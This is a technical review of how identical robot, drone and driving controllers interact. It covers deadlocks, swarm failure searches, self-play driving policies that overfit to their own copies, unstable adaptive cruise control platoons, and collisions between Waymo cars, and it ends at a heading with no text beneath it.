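Two such robots get stuck when they start face to face, each with its goal behind the other. If the safe distance is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second, they may close at no more than 1.33 metres per second when 3 metres apart, 0.75 at 2 metres, and about 0.1 at 1.1 metres, so they slow down and stop a metre apart. Both robots and both goals lie on one line, so neither robot's command ever includes the sideways movement needed to get past.

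Grover and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the two robots' speed settings are. This is useful to testers because it shows that not every difference between copies breaks a tie. A faster robot still stops, but in a different place. To break the tie, the difference has to push at least one of the robots sideways.

Grover and colleagues prove that three robots with identical settings also get stuck if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and head across its centre. They stop in a smaller triangle, each blocked by the other two. The number of ways to get stuck grows quickly with the number of robots. For four robots, Grover and colleagues count 18 arrangements, treating two as different if the robots have swapped places.

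The survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists doorways, hallways, intersections and corners as the places where robots usually get stuck. In each, the preferred paths of two or more robots overlap in a space that fits only one. Most such encounters involve two to four robots, so a tester can cover many of them with short simulations. People avoid the problem easily because one slows down just enough for the other to go through first.

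### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is a small random push, but Grover and colleagues warn that the robots may get stuck again because the same controller resumes when the push ends. In their method, the robots detect that they have stopped, rotate around each other at the safe distance until they have swapped places, and then drive on. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots using this method reach their goals.

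A keep-right rule is also easy to add. In one version, a stuck robot temporarily moves its goal to the right. *Online Distributed Trajectory Planning for Quadrotor Swarm with Feasibility Guarantee* (2021) notes that this often causes another deadlock when there are many obstacles, since the space to the right may be occupied. The paper's method prioritizes robots by distance from the goal, and each robot ignores those with lower priority when it plans its path. Two robots at exactly the same distance would still need another rule.

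Robots can also change speed instead of direction. *LIVEPOINT* derives how large the change has to be. If two robots of length l are both at distance d from the point where their paths cross, the first has to travel d + l to clear it while the second travels d. The first must therefore be faster by a factor of about

1 + l/d

At five robot lengths from the crossing, the first robot only has to go 1.2 times as fast as the second, but at one robot length it has to go twice as fast, so breaking the tie early takes a smaller speed difference. LIVEPOINT's proof assumes that the two speeds already differ slightly, so it doesn't cover robots moving at exactly the same speed.

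Several recent systems restore some central control, but only where robots are in each other's way. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots follow their own learned policy until they detect a deadlock. A planner then computes a joint route for the robots involved, and they return to their own policy after following it. Pan, Wang and Ayanian (2025), in *Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm*, divide the space into cells and plan joint paths within each cell. They ran their method with up to 142 simulated robots and 24 small physical quadrotors. Such hybrids can break ties, but they need working communication when the robots are closest together.

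### Published deadlock rates

Published deadlock rates depend so heavily on the layout that they are a poor guide to how often robots in ordinary use get stuck. LIVEPOINT compared its method with others in simulation, using two quadrotors that started equally far from a doorway or an intersection, with 50 runs of each. A planner that uses control barrier functions deadlocked in all 50 runs at the intersection and collided in all 50 at the doorway. LIVEPOINT's method succeeded in every run.

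ORCA's avoidance rule led to collisions in all 100 runs, but LIVEPOINT ran it inside its own control framework, so the result does not show how ORCA performs as designed. Every method in the comparison succeeded in either all or none of its runs in each layout, so the 50 runs per layout were probably near-copies of one encounter. If so, they provide little more evidence than a single run.

*Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) gives more informative figures from 1,000 simulated runs. With eight robots, 81% of runs succeeded when each robot planned alone and 96% when a central program resolved conflicts. The robots that planned alone also recomputed their routes four times as often. Some of the failed runs may have had causes other than deadlock, and the gap between the two systems was widest with eight robots. If the runs were divided evenly among the team sizes and the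 two systems, each percentage comes from only about 50 runs, so the gap is probably real but could easily be several points smaller or larger.

### Searching for failures in a swarm

Doorway tests only find failures in layouts that someone has thought of. SwarmFuzz, which Yao and colleagues extended in 2026, searches for failures automatically. It gives one drone in a simulated swarm a false position, 5 or 10 metres to the side of the true one, and looks for cases where this makes another drone crash or stop making progress. It does not count collisions of the misled drone itself.

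Yao and colleagues tested two published swarm controllers. Swarms using the Vicsek controller, which other researchers had flown on 30 real drones, had to fly past one obstacle to a destination 233.5 metres away. Swarms using the Olfati-Saber controller had to explore an area with 14 obstacles. No mission ended in a collision when all position readings were correct. For each setting, the table shows the percentage of 100 missions in which the newer version of SwarmFuzz found a failure.

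| Controller and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek, 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

Larger swarms fail more often, which Yao and colleagues attribute to crowding. A larger swarm also gives the search more pairs of drones to try, so part of the increase may come from the search having more chances to find a failure.

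An earlier version of the tool found no failures in the Olfati-Saber controller, while the newer version found them in 86.5% of missions on average. The earlier version ranked the drones by an estimate of how strongly they influence each other, and the estimate did not fit this controller. A tester who had used only the earlier version could have concluded that the controller was safe. Ranking the drones can still work better than choosing them at random. In the Vicsek controller with five drones and a 10-metre error, the earlier version found failures in 49% of missions and random search in 8%.

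### Where the fault lies

Failures in the Vicsek controller come from the balance between the terms in its command. Suppose the obstacle term pushes a drone to the right at 2 metres per second and a neighbour on the left pulls it back at 1, so the drone passes the obstacle on the right. If the neighbour then drifts further left because its position reading is wrong, the pull grows to 2 metres per second, the two terms cancel, and the drone flies into the obstacle. The drone's sensors are working and its program adds the terms correctly, but the weight on keeping formation is too high for this situation.

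The Olfati-Saber controller gives obstacles priority. Its failures involved two drones that both had correct position readings, whereas the Vicsek failures always involved an obstacle. In one Olfati-Saber failure, a drone got trapped between an obstacle and its neighbours, and another drone ran into the trapped one. In another, two drones steered around obstacles onto crossing paths.

So the failures lie in how members react to each other. Any aircraft that moved and reported its position as the misled drone does would probably have the same effect, even if it weren't a copy. The copies matter because every other member has the same weights, so any of them could be the drone that crashes. Yao and colleagues did not try giving one member a different controller, which would show how much of the problem depends on the whole swarm sharing one controller.

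Yao and colleagues describe SwarmFlawFinder as a tool that sends a hostile extra drone into a swarm to expose flaws in the swarm's logic. Although the attack comes from outside, the flaws it exposes may lie in how the swarm's members react to each other. Swarmbug, a 2021 tool cited in *CaRE* (2023), looks for configuration bugs, which are settings that make a robot misbehave even if the code is correct. If every drone in a swarm loads the same settings, they all share the bug.

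### An attacker compared with ordinary error

SwarmFuzz assumes an attacker who knows the swarm's route and control program and transmits false satellite signals to one drone. The attacker can change a sensor reading but can't take control of any drone, so every drone still runs the tested policy. SwarmFuzz is therefore much closer to a search for failures among copies of the same policy than to a test with a hostile drone.

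Yao and colleagues chose errors of 5 and 10 metres because many protection systems ignore errors that small, which normal satellite positioning can also produce. But ordinary errors change over time, and drones flying close together often share them, so the distances between the drones barely change. The attacker's error affects only one drone, stays constant, and has the direction and duration that do the most harm.

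Unlike adaptive stress testing, the search also doesn't account for how likely an error is. As with the ACAS X searches, the percentages in the table are therefore not crash rates. To look for accidental failures, a tester could keep the simulator and the definition of failure, draw position errors for all drones from a model of real receivers, and score each path by its likelihood. Such a search might find some, because the Olfati-Saber swarms failed after false readings that lasted only 1.15 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds for the Vicsek swarms.

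### What the simulations leave out

Simulated drones usually measure positions perfectly, but the sensor noise in real drones can prevent some deadlocks. Grover and colleagues could not get two real wheeled robots to block each other head-on, because noise kept them from lining up exactly, so they had to program the robots to start as if they were already stuck. Three real robots did block each other, and someone had to intervene. A tester who finds a deadlock with the noise switched off should therefore rerun the test with noise to see whether the deadlock persists.

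Differences in hardware don't reliably break ties between drones. A drone with a weaker battery or a worn motor may fly a little slower, but the proof for two robots shows that a difference in speed alone need not help, though a slight pull to one side would. Yao and colleagues also left out wind and other environmental noise, which could push drones apart or into each other.

With radio delay, each robot using the half correction reacts to where the other was heading a moment ago. In the head-on example, suppose each robot knows the other's sideways speed only from the previous cycle. Starting from zero, both move sideways at 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.41 metres per second in successive cycles before settling at 0.5. At 0.44 and 0.41 they are briefly back on a collision course. The delay brings back the oscillation that the half correction had removed, though it dies out.

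*Robust MADER* (2022) measured how message delay affects planners that each drone runs for itself. One of them, a slowed-down version of EGO-Swarm, had a collision rate of 14% with no added delay, 25% with 50 milliseconds and 22% with 100. The rate doesn't rise steadily, so the comparison shows that delay can be harmful but not how much harm each extra millisecond does. Some of the 14% may come from the time messages take to arrive even without added delay.

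That paper's remedy is for each drone to check a new path against late messages before committing to it. This can guarantee safety only if the checking period is at least as long as the longest delay. The follow-up paper, *Robust MADER* (2023), found that drones also spent more time stopped when they waited for this check. Over five flights each on the same kind of network, the average time stopped was 2.5 seconds for the original planner and 9.7 seconds for the delay-proof one. These flights included real radio delay but not the satellite positioning errors that outdoor swarms face, because the drones got their positions partly from cameras in the room.

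## Driving policies trained and tested against themselves

Engineers tune the rules of most drone swarms by hand, but driving researchers increasingly use self-play, in which one policy drives every car in the simulator and learns from what happens to all of them. The policy has met its own copies billions of times before anyone tests it, so it is usually good at avoiding collisions with them. However, it can adapt to its copies so closely that it copes less well with other drivers.

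### One network in every car

At each step, every car feeds its own observation into the same neural network. The observation contains the car's speed, its next waypoint, the nearby lanes, and the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles. The network returns steering and acceleration commands, and each car then receives a reward, for example +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Because one network drives all the cars, the other traffic improves as fast as each car does and needs no separate program.

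*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained against copies of itself in a simulator called Gigaflow, which runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The paper reports a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run cost less than about $8,000.

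### Why the cars get different conditions

If every simulated car wanted the same things, the policy would only ever meet one kind of driver. Gigaflow therefore gives each car its own random conditions. They set its size, the type of road user it represents, and how much weight its reward puts on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights. Write c for a car's conditions. Two copies then act as follows:

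a_A = π(o_A, c_A) and a_B = π(o_B, c_B)

Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each car knows its own conditions but not the others', so it has to judge other drivers by how they move.

Conditioning the copies differently can also break a tie. If two cars reach a narrow gap from opposite sides at the same moment, the one that gives less weight to avoiding collisions will probably go first.

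Sisask and colleagues trained their policies in the same way for Tartu and measured how much these weights matter. They drew each car's collision weight uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of the collisions late in training, although only about a fifth of all pairs contain such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, perhaps because one careful driver can prevent only some collisions.

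They also gave each car a slightly different response to the steering and accelerator, and hid these differences from the policy. Without them, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complicated vehicle physics.

A robotaxi operator would probably choose one cautious setting for the whole fleet. The cars on the street would then be more alike than those in training and would lose a difference that had helped them break ties. A tester should therefore run the copies with the setting the operator will use, not the training mixture.

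### How Gigaflow performed

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a driving policy against copies of itself, with every car set to put safety first and the random errors in how the cars moved reduced. On average, a car covered more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States.

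The two figures measure different things. The simulated cars met only cautious copies of themselves and received each other's positions and speeds instead of working them out from camera images. Police reports also miss many small crashes, and one estimate for San Francisco is as high as one crash per 24,800 kilometres. The Gigaflow figure is still strong evidence that copies can drive together for a very long time without colliding, at least in simulation.

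In a smaller test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway, and every car ran the same policy. After a billion training steps, the cars avoided each other, but only those in the right-hand lane got through. After 10 billion steps, cars from the left lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion they all did, with the two lanes taking turns.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy in three public benchmarks, where other programs control the surrounding traffic. In two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that speeds a car up or slows it down according to its distance from the car in front. The policy scored higher than the best specialised policies in all three benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed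 these collisions and judged only five, all in Waymax, to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing their own system, but their judgment is clearly right in many of the other cases, such as those where pedestrians walked into a stationary car.

### Taking turns without traffic rules

The Tartu policies did much worse than Gigaflow in the same benchmarks. Their networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Sisask and colleagues trained the policies on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes because they want to drive a real car there. The policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The better of the two collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

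Some of the failures come from the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red light's stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Every copy of the policy has learned this behaviour.

In the 63 scenes where two copies met at a junction or roundabout without colliding, one car was on the main road and the other was on a side road with a stop line, where it should have given way. In 59% of these scenes, the car on the main road gave way instead. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the order changed in only one scene. The copies evidently coordinate who goes first without using the traffic rule.

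A human driver would follow the rule, so the copy might pull out in front of a human on the main road who expects to have priority, or both might wait when the human is on the side road. If the policy kept to its habit with every driver, one of these problems would arise in up to 59% of such meetings. The real figure is probably lower because the policy also reacts to what the other car does, but the study did not test this.

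### How much worse the policies do in other traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark for measuring such gaps. It contains 1,000 difficult scenes from recorded traffic. One car runs the policy under test, and the tester chooses what controls the others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane.

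The table gives average scores out of 100. The rule-based planner assumes that other cars keep their current velocity, and the imitation model learned from recorded human driving.

| Tested driver | Among cars run by the self-play policy | Among IDM cars | Among cars run by the imitation model | Among replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
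| Imitation model | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy does best among its own copies, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it has overfitted to them. The scores alone are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear. Replacing the self-play cars with IDM cars lowers the self-play policy's score by 22%, but it also lowers the score of the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, by 17%. Much of the drop probably occurs because IDM traffic is harder to get through.

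The collision rates are more convincing. Throughout 100 billion training steps, the self-play policy caused almost no collisions when driving among its copies and about ten times as many among IDM cars. The collision rate among IDM cars did not fall steadily with training.

Whether the other cars are exact copies may matter less than their general style of driving. *CounterPlay* used the same benchmark to test a different self-play policy, trained with varied conditions for the cars. It scored 60.6 among cars run by its own network at the same setting, 66.8 among cars run by the separately trained policy from BehaviorBench, 55.7 among recordings and 49.0 among IDM cars. The earlier study of policies for new cities also found that independently trained versions drove together about as well as copies did.

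Policies trained by self-play therefore seem to behave alike in many ways, even if they have never interacted. This is good news for streets with several robotaxi companies, if their policies learn in similar ways. It also means that testing a policy against a separately trained self-play policy may miss the same failures as testing it against copies of itself.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

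Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to teach a self-play policy human habits with very little data. Their method has two steps:

1. They train a small network to imitate recorded human driving and then freeze it.
2. They train the driving policy by self-play, with an extra penalty whenever its choices differ from those of the frozen network.

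The training program minimises

L = L_self-play + λ · D(imitator, policy)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy chooses each action as often as the imitator would and grows as they diverge. The weight λ is only 0.075, so the policy can depart from the imitator where this earns enough reward. It needs to, because the imitator drives badly: after 30 minutes of data it succeeded in only about a third of test scenes.

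The table shows the percentage of 10,000 new scenes in which the policy had a collision. Some of the recorded cars run into the tested car from behind because they cannot react. The last column leaves out collisions that were not the tested car's fault.

| Training | Among copies | Among recordings | Among recordings, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| With 10 minutes of human driving | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
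| With 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| With 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| With 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Thirty minutes of human data cut the collisions that the policy caused among recorded cars by two thirds, and more data added little. Human data also made the collisions less violent, reducing the share that involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour from 23% to 2%.

The human data also helped the copies drive with each other. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the resulting policies keep longer distances, cut in less and give way more. They are also slower, taking about 6.4 seconds to finish a scene that the pure self-play policy finished in 3.8. A policy that learns only to reach its goal without crashing tends to rush, and when every copy rushes, they learn to leave each other just enough room.

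However, the gap between copies and recordings did not close. Counting all collisions, the gap was 1.7 percentage points for pure self-play and 1.8 with 30 minutes of human data. In the 200 hardest scenes, the policies with human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

Replayed recordings are only a stand-in for people, and a second test of the idea gave mixed results. *CounterPlay* added a similar penalty to a policy that had already completed 100 billion steps of self-play. On the difficult BehaviorBench scenes, the average score was 58.7, the same as after further self-play without human data. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, it was 69.9, compared with 68.2 without human data. Human data may have more effect early in training, before the copies have settled into their own way of driving.

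*SPACeR* (2025) also steers self-play towards human behaviour, but it uses a large model of human driving that, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, was trained on 500,000 recorded scenes. Their result suggests that most of this data isn't needed to avoid collisions. It may still be needed for realism, since the large imitation model in their comparison resembled human driving more closely than their policies did.

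### Policies that have never met a copy

The gap also appears when policies train without copies of themselves and are then tested with them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only against replayed recordings. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of recorded scenes, a lower rate than any policy in the table. When every car ran the same policy, the rate was 0.8% to 1.2%. The first rate counts only at-fault collisions and the second may count all collisions, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

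A likely reason is that the recorded cars had already reacted to the car that the policy replaces. Suppose a human driver once braked to let that car merge. In the replay, the gap opens whatever the policy does, so the policy learns to rely on other cars making room. When one copy joins a motorway from a slip road as another approaches on the motorway, each may then rely on the other to make room.

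The large imitation model also collided more often when it controlled every car (6.1% of scenes) than when it drove in recorded traffic (4.4%). But it also left the road in over half of the scenes with copies, so something besides their interaction must have gone wrong.

Developers can easily overlook this gap because the usual benchmarks don't test for it. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving system whose first stage uses reinforcement learning in nuPlan scenes. By default, the policy controls only one car in each scene. Most other vehicles follow a version of IDM, a few may brake suddenly in front of the policy's car, and pedestrians replay their recorded movements.

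In another configuration, called self-play, the policy also controls some of the surrounding cars. Xiaomi's team uses this configuration in training for real-world driving, because cars that follow simple rules or recordings don't respond as real drivers do. On the nuPlan benchmark, self-play improved the results only slightly. The team attributes this to the benchmark itself, in which the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and better interaction earns no extra points.

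That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark cannot confirm it. A developer who chose between the two kinds of training by nuPlan score would still have little reason to include copies. The default policy averaged 93 out of 100 on nuPlan, higher than a replay of the human drivers. A developer could deploy such a policy across a whole fleet without anyone having simulated a street where every car runs it.

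### Repairing the failures that self-play repeats

*CounterPlay* aims to fix the long hesitations its driving policy still showed after 100 billion steps of self-play. On the difficult BehaviorBench scenes, the policy caused a collision in 3.8% of cases but ran out of time in 23.1%. Further self-play fixed only 4.9% of these timeouts.

The method goes back to a point before the failure and lets the car try again in a different style:

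1. During self-play, the simulator stores its full state every half second, and a second network estimates how well things are likely to go for each car.
2. When a car fails, the program looks back over the last few seconds for the latest moment at which the estimate was still good.
3. From that moment, it reruns the scene with five sets of conditions for that car, from cautious to aggressive. All the other cars keep their own conditions and react.
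4. It keeps a rerun only if the car reaches its goal and no other car has a new or earlier accident.
5. It repeats the best rerun with fresh random numbers, to rule out luck.
6. It trains the policy to drive that way under its normal conditions.

Write V_max for the highest estimate in the period before the failure and V_f for the estimate at the failure itself. A moment counts as good enough if its estimate is at least

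V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f)

with ρ set to 0.5. If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 by the time of the failure, the threshold is 0.5, and the rerun starts at the last stored moment with an estimate of 0.5 or more.

With 1 billion additional training steps, 1% of the original number, the method repaired 45.9% of the timeouts. The average score rose from 58.5 to 66.6, while the same amount of additional ordinary self-play raised it to 58.7. At-fault collisions fell from 3.75% to 2.57%, but ordinary self-play reduced them more, to 2.17%.

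Most of these timeouts probably happened because the policy was too hesitant, a mistake it would make with any partner, rather than because of ties. Many occurred among replayed cars, which cannot wait for anyone. Rerunning scenes only in the aggressive style achieved almost the whole gain, with a score of 65.8. Rerunning them without changing style achieved only 59.8, so chance alone seldom ended the waiting.

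The repair could create a new problem once every car has it. In the tests, one updated car drives among cars that have not had the same update. If every car becomes more assertive, two copies that used to wait for each other may both go. The safety check in step 4 reduces this risk during training, but the study leaves the effect on surrounding vehicles to future work. Testing the updated policy in every car would take little effort, since the simulator already supports it.

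### Training other road users to cause a failure

Some researchers train the surrounding traffic to make a driving policy fail. *CounterPlay* cites two such methods, ADV-0 and AWM, which then use these outside adversaries to improve the policy.

These methods and self-play expose different failures, as the table shows.

| What drives the other cars | Failures it exposes well | Failures it tends to miss |
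|---|---|---|
| Trained adversaries | Late reactions to cut-ins and sudden braking | Standoffs, and collisions that need two copies |
| Copies, in ordinary self-play | Frequent collisions and standoffs among copies | Rare failures, and habits that only copies share |
| Separately trained policies | Reliance on one policy's particular habits | Habits common to all self-play policies |
| Recorded human traffic | Clashes with human driving habits | Anything that depends on how others react |

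An adversary rewarded for causing crashes gets no reward for yielding at a junction, so it won't find a standoff in which two cautious cars each wait for the other. A tester could reward it for causing delay instead, but it might then park in front of the tested car.

Ordinary self-play only samples meetings between copies. If two copies collide once in 10 million meetings, the collision occurs occasionally in training but has little effect on the policy. Finding such a case requires a directed search like the one Lee and colleagues ran on ACAS X.

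Neither Gigaflow nor any of the 2026 studies described above both tested a policy against trained adversaries and searched for failures among its copies. A comparison of the two methods would be fairly easy to set up. Both searches would need to start from the same scenes and penalise unlikely events by the same measure, or the adversary would cause more failures just by driving absurdly. The tester would also need a rule for deciding which collisions a careful driver could have avoided, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is one candidate.

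The tester could then replace the adversary with a copy of the policy, as suggested for collisions between aircraft. If the copy often causes the same collision, the fleet can produce that failure by itself. If it never does, the failure matters mainly in mixed traffic. A policy that passes both searches could still fail with real people, because all the drivers in the searches are simulated.

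## Road experiments and incidents with fleets of identical vehicles

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is common on new cars, so public roads already carry rows of cars that run the same controller. ACC holds a speed set by the driver and slows the car when it gets too close to the one ahead. Engineers have tested rows of ACC cars on real roads, and these tests are the best controlled evidence outside simulation of how copies of the same controller interact.

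### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose the first car in a row briefly slows by 5 km/h and then recovers. The car behind slows too, then the next one. A row of vehicles following each other, called a platoon, is string stable if the slowdown shrinks as it passes backwards, and string unstable if it grows, as *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) defines the terms. If every car multiplies the slowdown by the same factor g, the car in position n behind the leader slows by

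slowdown_n = gⁿ × slowdown_0

With g = 1.2, each car slows by only a fifth more than the one in front, but the slowdown is 2.5 times as large after five cars and 6.2 times as large after ten. A slowdown of 5 km/h therefore grows to about 12 km/h and then 31 km/h.

A car overshoots because it reacts late. By the time it brakes, the gap has shrunk, and it can only reopen the gap by driving more slowly than the car ahead for a while. Engineers often describe this with a simple formula for the car's acceleration:

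acceleration = k₁(s − s₀ − τv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap, v the car's own speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The car aims for a gap of s₀ metres plus τ seconds of driving, and k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly it corrects errors in the gap and in the speed. If the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular wave of frequency ω, the follower multiplies the wave by g, where

g² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²)

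Multiplying this out shows that g never exceeds 1, whatever the frequency, if and only if

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.2, the left side is 0.825, so the platoon is unstable. Waves with a period of about 27 seconds grow the most, by a factor of about 1.18 at each car. Lengthening the time gap to 2.9 seconds would make the platoon stable, but other drivers would cut into the longer gap. Raising k₂ to 0.6 would also work, though each car would then react sharply to every small change in the speed of the one ahead. Real cars also respond with a delay, which the formula leaves out and which makes stability harder to reach.

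Human drivers produce the same waves, so amplification does not require copies. In a mixed row, cars multiply a slowdown by different factors, and one car that damps it can offset several that amplify it. Four cars with a factor of 1.2 and one with a factor of 0.5 leave the slowdown almost unchanged, because 1.2⁴ × 0.5 is about 1.04. In a row of copies, every car has the same factor, so if the policy amplifies slowdowns, no car damps them.

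### What the road tests measured

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a model with a response delay to each car's data, and all seven fitted models were string unstable.

They then checked one of the seven with a platoon of cars of the same year, make and model. A 6 mph slowdown at the front grew about 4.2 times to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off. A factor of 1.2 per car would produce that growth in just under eight cars.

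The switching off is probably the more worrying result, because the driver at the back has to take over just when the traffic ahead is slowing most. A driverless car has nobody to hand control to, so its software has to handle the end of the wave.

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) describes a 2003 study of three ACC cars whose simulations predicted substantial overshoots, and a 2014 experiment in which Milanés and colleagues found a real platoon unstable. The paper's own model, fitted to data from a recent electric luxury sedan, also indicated instability.

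*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews later work. In a 2021 test, two ACC cars following a human driver were string unstable, and oscillations grew quickly in longer platoons. In a test with three ACC cars between two human drivers, the ACC systems worsened stability and energy use. Seven ACC cars drove almost 500 kilometres together on public roads, but other drivers kept changing lanes into the group, which made it hard to keep together.

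That last difficulty limits how far these results apply to everyday traffic, where long rows of identical cars seldom form by chance and human drivers break them up. The tests are closer to what happens when a company, such as a truck operator, deliberately sends its vehicles along the same route.

Besides lengthening the gaps, designers can do two main things. They can have cars send each other their speeds and braking by radio, so that a follower can act before the gap changes, or they can accept some amplification and limit the length of the platoon. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) takes the second approach because the goal is small gaps that don't grow with speed. It simulates 30 identical vehicles, more than the maximum of 20 suggested by earlier work, and tracks how much harder each must accelerate or brake than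 the one ahead. The platoon is too long once a vehicle near the back would have to brake harder than it can.

Field experiments have shown that an automated car can also damp traffic waves that other vehicles create, and the CIRCLES project has tested the idea with 100 specially controlled vehicles in real traffic. Running one policy in many cars can therefore be an advantage if the policy's amplification factor is below 1, meaning that each car passes on smaller speed changes than it receives.

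### Two robotaxis leave their parking spaces

Evidence from robotaxi fleets is less controlled, and most of it comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo's fleet had 3,067 vehicles in January 2026, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021.

The clearest case of two copies colliding took place in a Phoenix car park in July 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a copy of the federal record, contains Waymo's description. Two Waymo cars were parked side by side, with car B to the left of car A. Car A reversed out and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. Car B then began to reverse, and while it was still reversing, A drove forward and hit B's right side with its front left corner. Both cars were driving themselves.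 Nobody was hurt, and a tow truck took both cars away.

The public record leaves out the exact day and the name of the place, but the incident is almost certainly the 30 July collision at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport. Waymo confirmed that collision and said neither car had passengers (LatestLY, 2025). The damage also matches the account in Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport*, in which one car's front left corner touched the other's front passenger door.

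It is harder to say whether the collision would have happened if only one of the cars had run the policy. Both cars tried to enter the same space at nearly the same time, and either could have prevented the collision by waiting. But A moved while B was already reversing, so A might have been just as likely to hit a car driven by a human. Waymo could find out by replaying its logs in simulation with a different driver in one of the cars, the replacement test proposed earlier for aircraft. It has not published such a test.

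### A dead end in San Francisco

On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco, blocking a third. Waymo said the two made "minor contact at a low speed" while making a multi-point turn on a congested street. Its roadside team then drove the cars back to the depot manually, according to Zhou (2025) in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*.

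A neighbour's video of three Waymo cars in San Francisco begins after two of them made contact. One car is facing uphill and seems to have touched another that was pulling out of a driveway. The third was coming from the other direction and appeared to stop when it sensed them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). A man who wanted to leave his garage was stuck behind the third car.

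The collision and the blockage may have different causes. A driverless car should stop after a collision, and it should also stop behind two cars that block the road. Three cars that each respond sensibly can still block a street until a person arrives. A human driver in the third car would probably have backed up to let the neighbour out.

Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that human drivers resolve such situations with eye contact and body language, while automated cars follow rigid rules and may hesitate when several meet. This explains the blockage better than it explains the contact. Automated cars need not hesitate, though, since the self-play policies from Tartu took turns at junctions without eye contact or body language. Nobody outside Waymo knows what its cars predicted each other would do.

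Two other recordings show Waymo cars blocking each other or other traffic without colliding. In November 2024, two of them waited behind a delivery van in San Francisco while a third, trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. Each side seems to have been waiting for the other to go first. In April 2024, six Waymo cars stopped at a motorway entrance where traffic cones stood in the way, and human drivers got out and moved the cones. All six cars stopped for the same obstacle and did not block each other. Stopping was a shared error if the cones left a way through.

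A stopped car can also cause the cars behind it to stop. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes several Waymo cars that stopped traffic in both directions because one had trouble entering a garage. Waiting behind a stopped car is normally right, but when a fleet returns to one garage, many cars do this and form a long queue.

Cruise, a former Waymo rival owned by General Motors, also had collisions between its own cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions two minor sideswipes, in April and May 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

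### Hitting the same thing twice

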